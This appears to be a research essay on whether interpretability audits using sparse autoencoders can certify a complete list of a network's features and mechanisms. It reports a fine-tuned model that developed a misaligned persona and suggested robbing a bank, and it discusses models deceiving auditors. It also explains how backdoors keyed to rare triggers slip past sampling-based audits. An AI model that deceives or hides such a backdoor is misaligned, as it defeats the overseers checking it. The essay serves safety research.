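# Whether interpretability audits can list every mechanism in a neural network

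## What an audit lists and what "complete" can mean

An interpretability audit is an inspection of a neural network's internals for mechanisms that could cause harm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that relates what happens inside a network to what the network does. In ordinary testing, the tester picks inputs and reads the outputs, and so learns only about those inputs. An auditor hopes that reading the internals will also reveal something about inputs nobody tried. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Whether an audit can miss a mechanism, and whether the auditor could tell, depends on what the audit lists and what counts as a complete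 list.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. It is a vector with one dimension for each number in the list, often thousands. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input.

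A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally, such as the text being in Korean. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say they have no single definition of "feature" they are confident in, and they offer three working ones. Research can proceed without a settled definition, but the lack of one is a problem for anyone who proposes to list every feature.

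A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Models can represent more features than that by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where a strongly active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely present, it stored extra ones despite the interference, which does little damage if the features seldom occur together.

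Because of superposition, an auditor cannot simply go through the neurons one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Features are also only part of a computation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out some computation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) compares circuits to programs and features to the variables those programs operate on. Safety auditors ultimately care about mechanisms, a broader term for any part of the model's computation that produces some behaviour, whether or not a tool has isolated it.

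### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for pulling features out of superposition is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a long list of values z₁, z₂, … zₘ, most of them zero and none negative. Its decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

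Each d is a direction the SAE has learned, and b is a constant offset. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its value z and direction d, and the dictionary is the full set of latent directions. An SAE normally has many more latents than its input has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activations.

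Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared reconstruction error pushes x̂ towards x, while the sparsity penalty, with weight λ, pushes the values towards zero. Some designs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Two numbers then describe the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary rebuilds:

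explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Many papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus this score.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to optimise reconstruction and sparsity. Its loss doesn't refer to the model's features, so a latent may or may not match one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the underlying structure as separate from these two training objectives.

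A small example shows what can go wrong. Take a two-dimensional activation space and three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). On some token A is present at strength 3, C at strength 1, and B is absent. The activation is

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (2.4, −0.8)

Now suppose the dictionary has only two latents, which point exactly along A and B. Since latent values cannot be negative, the closest reconstruction, ignoring the sparsity penalty, has A at 2.4 and B at 0, so x̂ = (2.4, 0). The remainder, (0, −0.8), has a squared length of 0.64, which is a tenth of the whole activation's 6.4.

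The missing feature, C, also causes an error in the value of a feature the dictionary does contain. The latent for A has the value 2.4, but A's true strength is 3. The remainder points straight down, not in the direction of C, so an auditor who used it to look for the missing feature would search in the wrong direction.

Averaging can also hide the error. Suppose C occurs in one activation out of a thousand, always in this way, the dictionary rebuilds all the others exactly, and the average squared distance from the mean is 4. The unexplained fraction is then 0.64 / 4,000, or 0.00016, so the dictionary explains 99.98 per cent of the variance even though it is missing a third of the features.

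### From dictionary to audit report

In an SAE-based audit, the auditors run the model over a large body of text and collect the activations at one or more layers. They train a dictionary on these activations and label its latents, usually by reading the passages on which each latent is most active or having another language model read them. They then test the labels by changing a latent's value and watching what the model does, and report what they found.

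OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an investigation that follows this course. Researchers had trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers in a narrow field such as car maintenance, and the model then gave unethical advice on unrelated matters too. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The researchers trained an SAE on the base model's activations and looked for latents that became more active after the bad training. They named one that stood out the "misaligned persona" latent, because the documents that activated it most were full of quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model in the opposite direction reduced them.

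If an auditor intervenes by replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, the remainder is lost too, so the measured effect combines the edit with the loss of the remainder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a cleaner method, which adds only the change in the decoded latents to the original activation. In the example above, switching off latent A this way leaves (0, −0.8), whereas switching it off in the reconstruction leaves (0, 0), which also removes the trace of C. Even a clean edit can mislead, because an intervention can change the model's answer through a route that the model was not using before, as in one case the survey describes.

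In an audit report, the description of what was not examined matters as much as the findings. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes an audit profile with two channels, one for behaviour that validated reference features account for and a residual channel for behaviour that falls outside them. Residual evidence gets priority for review, though it does not automatically indicate danger.

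Most audits leave much of the model unexamined. The OpenAI work described in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) began by selecting the latents that differed most between the model before and after the bad training. This is a sensible way to save effort when there is an earlier model to compare against, but it leaves the other latents unexamined. The developer Anthropic also uses such methods to investigate particular questions. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE features among several "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a sentence or two of explanation.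 An AI investigator applied it to transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. These uses are narrower than enumerative safety, which aims to guarantee safety by listing all of a model's features and checking each one.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Someone who calls such an analysis complete could be making any of four claims:

1. The dictionary rebuilds the activations.
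2. The rebuilt activations reproduce the model's behaviour on a test distribution, that is, on some specified range of inputs.
3. The list contains every feature.
4. The list contains every mechanism, including those that act only on inputs nobody sampled.

An SAE can score highly on rebuilding a layer's activations and still lose information that the model's behaviour depends on. Exact reconstruction would preserve the behaviour, because all later layers would compute what they computed before, but in practice auditors have only a score. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first has a variance of 10,000 and no influence on the output. The second is +1 or −1 and determines whether the model answers yes or no. An SAE that rebuilds only the first coordinate explains 99.99 per cent of the variance but loses the one that decides the answer.

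Real models come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values put up to 99.9 per cent of activation variance along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the overall FVU understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), which was roughly 890 for Qwen. Some of what the ordinary SAEs missed, though not necessarily all of it, mattered to the output. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the resulting SAEs did up to 44 per cent less damage to the models' predictions at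 the same sparsity.

A dictionary can reproduce a model's behaviour without providing a full list of its features. The usual test is to replace the activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a limiting case that passes any such test. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per activation can assign a latent to every point in the space. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, so the behaviour is intact, but it is a lookup table with no structure.

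Finite dictionaries show a milder version of the problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The reconstruction preserved the model's predictions nearly as well with 5 million tokens as with 500 million. Yet only 2 per cent of the latents strictly matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary, and only 29 per cent did at 50 million tokens. Two dictionaries of equal size that barely overlap cannot both be the full list, so preserving the model's predictions is weak evidence that a dictionary is complete. The comparison cannot show which dictionary is the better list.

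Counting the features a dictionary misses requires data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created such data by mixing 3,200 invented features, a few common and most rare, into 100 dimensions. All four SAE designs they tried reached about 71 per cent explained variance, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The data didn't come from a model whose behaviour could be reproduced, and 71 per cent leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the experiment tests how well a reconstruction score indicates feature recovery, not how well the best possible dictionary could do.

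The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a related completeness test, which checks whether the proposed variables carry enough information to compute the behaviour once irrelevant variation is removed. The test requires the variables to reproduce the behaviour, and the book recommends pairing it with stress tests on prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms.

**A list of every feature can still leave out mechanisms.** Suppose the list contains every feature, including "the year is 2031", "the user wants code" and "write flawed code". The model normally uses the last of these when somebody asks for an example of a bug. Let a be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and define b the same way for the second. A neuron in a later layer computes a + b − 1.5, outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and adds its output to the flawed-code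 direction. If only one of the two features is present, the result is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. If both are present, it outputs 0.5, which pushes the model towards writing flawed code.

If no sampled text combines the two, the dictionary can rebuild every sampled activation, the behaviour test can give a perfect result, and all three features can have correct labels, even though the mechanism is in the weights. A backdoor is a deliberate case of this, because somebody plants it to act only on a trigger.

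### Two kinds of dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" for two different gaps. Engels and colleagues use it for the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which anyone with the model and the SAE can compute for any activation. A few months earlier, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, had used it for the features an SAE has not learned, a gap nobody can compute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he observed that an SAE with 13 million features had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude, the model it was trained on, could answer questions about small coffee shops there. He inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained, most of them perhaps too rare for any dictionary to resolve.

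The two gaps overlap. In the worked example, feature C had no latent and left a reconstruction error. But reconstruction error can have sources other than rare features, and a feature that never occurs in the sampled text adds nothing to the measured error. From here on, "reconstruction error" refers to what Engels and colleagues measured, and "unresolved rare features" refers to what Olah described.

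## The case for listing every feature

No auditor can run a model on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. But training fixes the model's parts, and their number is finite. The case for listing every feature rests on this difference. If the same parts produce the behaviour on every input, an auditor who has checked all the parts has in a sense covered all the inputs.

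Elhage and colleagues made this case in their 2022 paper on superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and the most promising tool they could see was a list of all its features. Such a list would provide a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the model's computation, which would let them make claims about all of those units. It would also help auditors find problems that nobody has thought to test for, because they could examine every feature on the list.

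Machine learning usually deals in averages over a distribution of inputs. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that a claim such as "a model will never lie" is different, because it concerns the worst case and inputs unlike any in the training data. He suggests that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over" and so a way to cover all of a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) calls this ambition enumerative safety and credits it to Elhage and colleagues. Its definition also requires that people be able to understand the resulting explanation of the model's computations.

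### The argument step by step

None of these authors sets the reasoning out in numbered steps. Put that way, it runs roughly as follows, with X standing for some harmful behaviour such as lying to a user:

1. On every input, the model's features and the circuits connecting them produce everything the model does.
2. The auditor has a list of all the features.
3. With that list, the auditor can work out from the weights every circuit in which the features take part.
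4. The model could do X only by way of a circuit that the auditor would recognise as a circuit for X.
5. The auditor has gone through the circuits and found none of that kind.
6. Therefore the model will never do X.

The argument's conclusion covers every input. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), which applies mathematical logic to AI security, gives such a claim the form "for every input and every number of steps, no violation occurs". A single violation refutes the claim, but passing tests cannot establish it, however many are run. The argument above avoids this problem because it relies on covering every part of the model instead of on tests.

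The argument depends most on premise 2, that the list is complete. If features are missing, step 5 shows only that the auditor found no circuit for X among the features discovered so far. Premise 3 is also hard to meet, because thirty million features make about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. But the auditor can at least inspect all the weights, whereas nothing on the list shows that a feature is missing. A separate doubt about premise 1 is whether features are the right units at all.

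A complete list would fix the error in the earlier two-dimensional example, where a dictionary without feature C got feature A's strength wrong. With C's direction on the list, the only combination of two features with positive strengths that gives the activation (2.4, −0.8) is the true one, 3 × A + 1 × C. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same approach, which mathematicians call compressed sensing, should work with high probability in larger cases. It would convert an activation with superposed features into the one that a larger network without superposition would have had.

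The list would also make the weights readable. The earlier model writes flawed code when the year is 2031 and the user wants code. An auditor who can rely on premise 3 doesn't need a text that combines the two conditions. The auditor can look up what feeds into the "write flawed code" feature and find the neuron responsible. The position is attractive largely because it offers a way to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

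### Having a feature and using it

Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. A model that could not represent lying, for example, could not summarise a spy novel or warn somebody about a scam. So although a complete list of features would make it easy to check that a model has none for deceptive behaviour, they suggest a subtler claim about how the model uses such features: "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z."

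Someone then has to specify which circuits those are, which makes premise 4 harder than it looks. A ban on every link between deception and the model's output would be too broad, because a model writing dialogue for a con man needs such a link. The ban should cover only what the model tells the user in earnest, and that is hard to define in terms of features and weights. Olah raises a similar difficulty when he suggests that auditors may need to worry only about "deliberate" failures, but adds that it is very unclear how to capture the idea.

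Tracing how a model uses a feature is possible on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues started with a latent that predicts a closing bracket, in the last layer of a small language model. They picked 20 passages in which this latent was strongly active, switched off the previous layer's latents one at a time, and ranked them by how much the target latent's activation fell. Repeating this layer by layer gives a tree of causes. Because the tree is based on those 20 passages, it might omit a latent that drives the target only on other kinds of text. An auditor would have to work from the weights to show that a feature plays no part in a circuit on any input.

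Elhage and colleagues doubt that describing a model on a narrow range of text is enough, because useful statements about safety have to hold across the full distribution of inputs and outside it. In their toy models, features that tend to occur together are often represented by directions at right angles, so on a narrow enough range of text an auditor might read the model almost as if superposition did not exist. But an auditor might understand a model perfectly on customer-service chats and still know nothing about how it behaves as a coding agent.

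All of these authors present the plan as uncertain. Olah calls it a "north star" for research, but says there is a significant chance it won't work and describes the central idea as vague and highly speculative. Cunningham and colleagues hoped their method was a step towards it, but their dictionaries were clearly incomplete. When they replaced one layer's activations in the model Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstruction of them, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40.

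### Why the number of features may be manageable

If a model had billions of features, nobody could read the whole list, but Olah hopes that nobody would have to. Researchers study features because the space of possible activations is too vast to examine point by point. If there are also too many features to examine one by one, he proposes taking the same approach again and looking for structure among the features.

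The simplest structure is the feature family, a set of similar features that differ along some variable. Vision models have families whose members detect the same thing at different angles or sizes. Olah also cites language models with neurons for "token X in language Y". If a model had such features for 20,000 words in 50 languages, the list would need a million entries for them, but one rule with two variables would describe them all. In vision models, the weights follow the same pattern as the features, so understanding one member's circuit makes the others easier to understand.

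Researchers have since found something similar in a large language model using sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, first published in 2024, reports that latents with nearby directions tend to have related meanings. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. A single San Francisco latent in a dictionary of 1 million became two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million. Some of the new entries in a longer list are therefore refinements of old ones, but others are not. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents for which the researchers found no counterpart in the same region of the smallest.

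An auditor would still have to find the families among millions of entries, and Olah hopes the network's weights can help. When researchers build a vision network with separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that the weights of networks without branches contain the same grouping. The grouping breaks down in later layers of the branched networks, probably because of superposition, so researchers may have to deal with superposition before they can make this kind of map.

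Olah's other hope is universality, the recurrence of the same features in different networks. If universality holds strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope those models stop changing every year. Many features recur across vision models, and Olah expects universality to hold to at least some extent.

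Families and universality are good reasons to think that people could understand a very long list of features, but weaker reasons to think that people could check it for faults. Olah compares a network to a large database, which people can understand because it has structure, but someone auditing a database for fraud is looking for rows that break the pattern. An auditor who examines one member of a family and infers the rest will miss any member that behaves differently, and a catalogue of universal features will not include a fault found in only one model.

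Checking every entry would take an enormous amount of labour, which AI could supply. Cunningham and colleagues used a labelling procedure devised by researchers at OpenAI. They ran the model on 50,000 short passages and found the 20 on which a given latent was most active. GPT-4 read five of these and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity, token by token, on ten other passages, and the latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On average the latents scored better than individual neurons, but the first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so some labels were nearly useless. The procedure also skipped any latent that was active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages, so it could miss the rare faults an auditor is looking for.

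Olah accepts that automation may be necessary, but he would prefer a method that people can carry out themselves. If one AI audits another, somebody has to decide whether to trust the auditor. He also worries that many ways around this problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the long-standing goal as a kind of MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He argued that behavioural tests are a poor way to detect deceit because deceit makes outward behaviour unreliable. He reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used AI to label them, and he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, the list was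 at most about 3 per cent complete. It may have been shorter still, since only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* ever became active.

Amodei hoped for a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, rather than a guarantee. He gave Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Such a check-up can tolerate gaps in the list of features, but the word "never" in step 6 requires a complete list. Amodei also argued that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, they would still have to turn that knowledge into a way of reducing risk. By then, Olah had come to doubt that any dictionary could resolve the rarest features.

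In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned the evidence for superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 that became the textbook example of superposition. The circuit seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, and later neurons seemed to read it back out. He now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In versions with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

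Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues looked at the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. They estimate that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In his account, many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with a single job that then broadened. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

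He criticises the approach that starts from a list of hypothesised features and usually ignores the original network. Yet if he is right, premise 2 becomes almost trivial. Elhage and colleagues observed that in a network without superposition, one can list the features by listing the neurons, and the architecture fixes how many neurons there are. The neuron behind the flawed code of 2031 would be on the list from the start, even if no sampled text had activated it. The auditor would still have to label it correctly and work out what it does together with the other neurons.

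The evidence for this is promising but incomplete. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Even 2 to 4 per cent is a lot for an auditor to leave unexplained, since it means 20,000 to 40,000 in every million. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage or a piece of random text would activate the neuron. Predictions of the neuron's activity also repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage done by removing it. The agents even wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so their descriptions held to some extent beyond the sample. But the descriptions are most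 precise for a neuron's strongest activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were markedly harder to interpret than latents, and that 82 per cent of the latents examined had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. That work used an older model and older tools, and Cammarata blames weak tools for much of the earlier pessimism.

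Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. Both that figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could be roughly right if they measure different things. Researchers could know the main function of each neuron and still be far from knowing what millions of them do in combination, which premise 3 requires.

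On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real misbehaviour and the concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Both are reasons not to wait for a complete list, but they don't show whether one is possible.

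## The case that completeness cannot be certified

An auditor who relies on the argument for listing every feature needs both a complete list and a reason to believe that it is complete. A dictionary might by luck contain every feature of a model while the people who trained the dictionary have no way of knowing. They would need a certificate of completeness, which is a justified statement, with a known error rate or a proof, that nothing relevant is missing from the list. Doubts about ever getting one come from the logic of lists, the statistics of sampling and the resources a proof would require, and some of these doubts apply more broadly than others.

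### What tests of the entries leave open

Suppose an auditor has a list of a million features and tests every one. Each label correctly predicts when the feature is active, and changing the feature's strength changes the model's behaviour as expected. This is strong evidence that the entries are real. Whether it is also evidence that the model has no other features depends on Bayes' rule:

odds after the tests = odds before × P(results | list complete) / P(results | list incomplete)

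If the model has another feature that never occurred in the test passages, the test results would have been the same without it, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A missing feature that did occur can leave a trace, as feature C did when it lowered the measured strength of A from 3 to 2.4. But auditors have most reason to fear the features that don't occur during the tests.

The evidence for the mechanisms an audit lists can also be weaker than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The paper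 recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses about what the network computes. This should remove many false entries from the list, but it can only test explanations against rival hypotheses that someone has thought of.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford built an argument about science, known as the problem of unconceived alternatives, on this limitation. It concerns eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all of its competitors. Such an inference is reliable only if the true answer was among the candidates. A century before Stanford, the physicist Pierre Duhem asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

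Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* supports Duhem's worry with historical cases. Scientists repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of while missing another that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists adopted. Darwin, for example, supposed that particles from every part of a parent's body collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never properly conceived of the alternative that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same line of germ cells. He infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

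An auditor who concludes that no circuit in a model produces some harmful behaviour is making an eliminative inference of this kind, because the auditor can recognise only the kinds of circuit that somebody has thought of. Interpretability is a young field, but it may already have an example in the car circuit in InceptionV1, which Cammarata helped discover and reinterpreted years later.

*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) reports Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford's argument merely combines two older ones: that evidence can fit several theories, and that most successful past theories turned out to be false. Even if it does, it could still apply to audits. Other critics say that past failures arose from particular circumstances, which need not recur. Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, suggests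 shifting the debate to what scientists' role obliges them to do about alternatives they may have missed. Auditors could likewise have a duty to keep looking for missing mechanisms, whether or not they can ever finish the search.

A more damaging objection concerns which alternatives count. Almost any theory has some unconceived rival, so Stanford needs the missing rivals to be relevant ones. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers defining relevance by objective probability, by current scientists' judgments of probability, or by past scientists' judgments. It argues that none of these definitions makes the historical argument as strong as it first seems. Auditors face a version of this problem. A missing feature for a rare spelling of a place name makes the list incomplete without making the model dangerous, so auditors learn little about risk from the mere possibility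 that some feature is missing.

Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes the challenge as the possibility of several well-confirmed accounts of nature's "otherwise inaccessible workings". A network's workings, by contrast, are accessible, at least in the sense that an auditor can copy the weights, run them on any input and change any number. Stanford also accepts that eliminative inference usually works in everyday life, where people have a good idea of the possibilities. A mechanic who has ruled out the battery, the starter and the fuel supply is reasoning well, because somebody designed the car and a list of its parts exists.

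People can sometimes show that a list has no gaps. In 1913 the physicist Henry Moseley found that the elements' X-ray frequencies follow a regular sequence that matches their atomic numbers. Because atomic numbers are whole numbers, chemists could see which places in the periodic table were still empty, and that no undiscovered element could sit between two neighbouring numbers. More careful tests of iron and copper would never have shown this, because it required a rule that generates the whole list. A network's architecture provides such a rule for neurons and weights, which is part of the appeal of Cammarata's approach. Nobody has found one for features in superposition, and the search is even harder if different dictionaries can describe the same model equally well.

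### What a random sample can rule out

An auditor without such a rule might fall back on statistics. Let p be the probability that a mechanism acts on any one token. The auditor draws n tokens independently, and the mechanism acts on none of them, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which so long a silence would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

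n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered.

An auditor who sees nothing in a billion tokens can therefore put the rate below about 3 in a billion. If the model then processes a trillion tokens a day, the mechanism could still act up to about 3,000 times a day, though the true number may be zero. To lower that limit to once a day, the auditor would need to check 3 trillion tokens, or three days of the model's entire traffic. In general, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a mechanism will act less than once on average during a deployment, an auditor needs a sample three times the size of the deployment.

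The bound is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, tokens from the same conversation are not independent. If conversations average 1,000 tokens and the mechanism tends to act throughout a conversation or not at all, a billion tokens provide only a million independent draws, and the ceiling becomes 3,000 whole conversations a day. Second, an auditor usually wants to apply the bound to many mechanisms at once. For a million mechanisms, keeping the chance of any error at 5 per cent requires replacing 0.05 in the derivation with 0.05 divided by a million, which raises the 3 to about 17.

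The bound also depends on where the sample comes from. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger, such as a random string of 20 characters, that they can enter at will but that has almost no chance of appearing in the auditor's text. Sampling more ordinary text does not help against such a trigger, and this is true independently of the formal results on hiding backdoors.

Auditors can solve part of this problem because they don't have to sample at random from ordinary use. They can draw inputs from a collection in which every input that sets off the mechanism is at least k times as common as in ordinary use. If none of n draws sets it off, the bound for ordinary use falls from 3/n to 3/(kn). With k at 1,000, the ceiling of 3,000 a day becomes 3 a day. This works well for faults the auditor can describe, such as bad advice about medicines, but the auditor cannot know k for a fault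 nobody has imagined.

For some harms, a bound on the rate is also enough. A developer that can tolerate 3,000 clumsy answers in a trillion tokens can get a statement with a known error rate, which is one of the two forms a certificate can take. But the statement is about how often a specified event happens, so it doesn't cover events that nobody specified.

A different estimate does cover the unspecified ones, at least in part. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War for codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

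unseen probability ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If we remove one observation from the sample, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind appeared only once. The share of observations whose kind appears only once is therefore a fair estimate of how often the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose auditors record a million observations, each of one active feature, and 500 features appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next observation will reveal an unlisted feature is 500 / 1,000,000, or 0.05 per cent. This appears to measure how incomplete the list is, which would be very useful for an audit.

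The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen features, not their number. The 0.05 per cent could consist of 500 features that each appear once in a million observations, or 500,000 that each appear once in a billion. Auditors could not tell these cases apart from the sample, because both predict about 500 features seen once. A small total probability also does not mean a small danger, since a mechanism that acts once a year might do more harm than one that acts every minute. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only to the distribution that the auditors sampled.

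The estimate also relies on recognizing a new species when one appears, as a naturalist usually can with an unknown butterfly. This limit matters most for dictionaries, because an SAE has no latent for a feature it has not learned, so the auditor records nothing new when that feature occurs. Counting the latents that were active exactly once would estimate how much of the dictionary the sample has not yet activated, but not what the dictionary lacks. The mechanism described earlier, which writes flawed code when the year is 2031, is even harder to catch this way, because every feature in it is already in the dictionary and only the combination is new.

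Neurons don't have this recognition problem because an auditor can tell with certainty which neuron is active. The estimate therefore works well for neurons on the sampled text, but it is hardly needed, since the architecture already specifies how many neurons there are.

### Proof over every input

A proof could certify completeness where a sample cannot, if anyone could find one. In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. "Never produces harmful output" is one such property. The theorem does not rule out establishing it for a particular neural network, because it only excludes an algorithm that works for every program.

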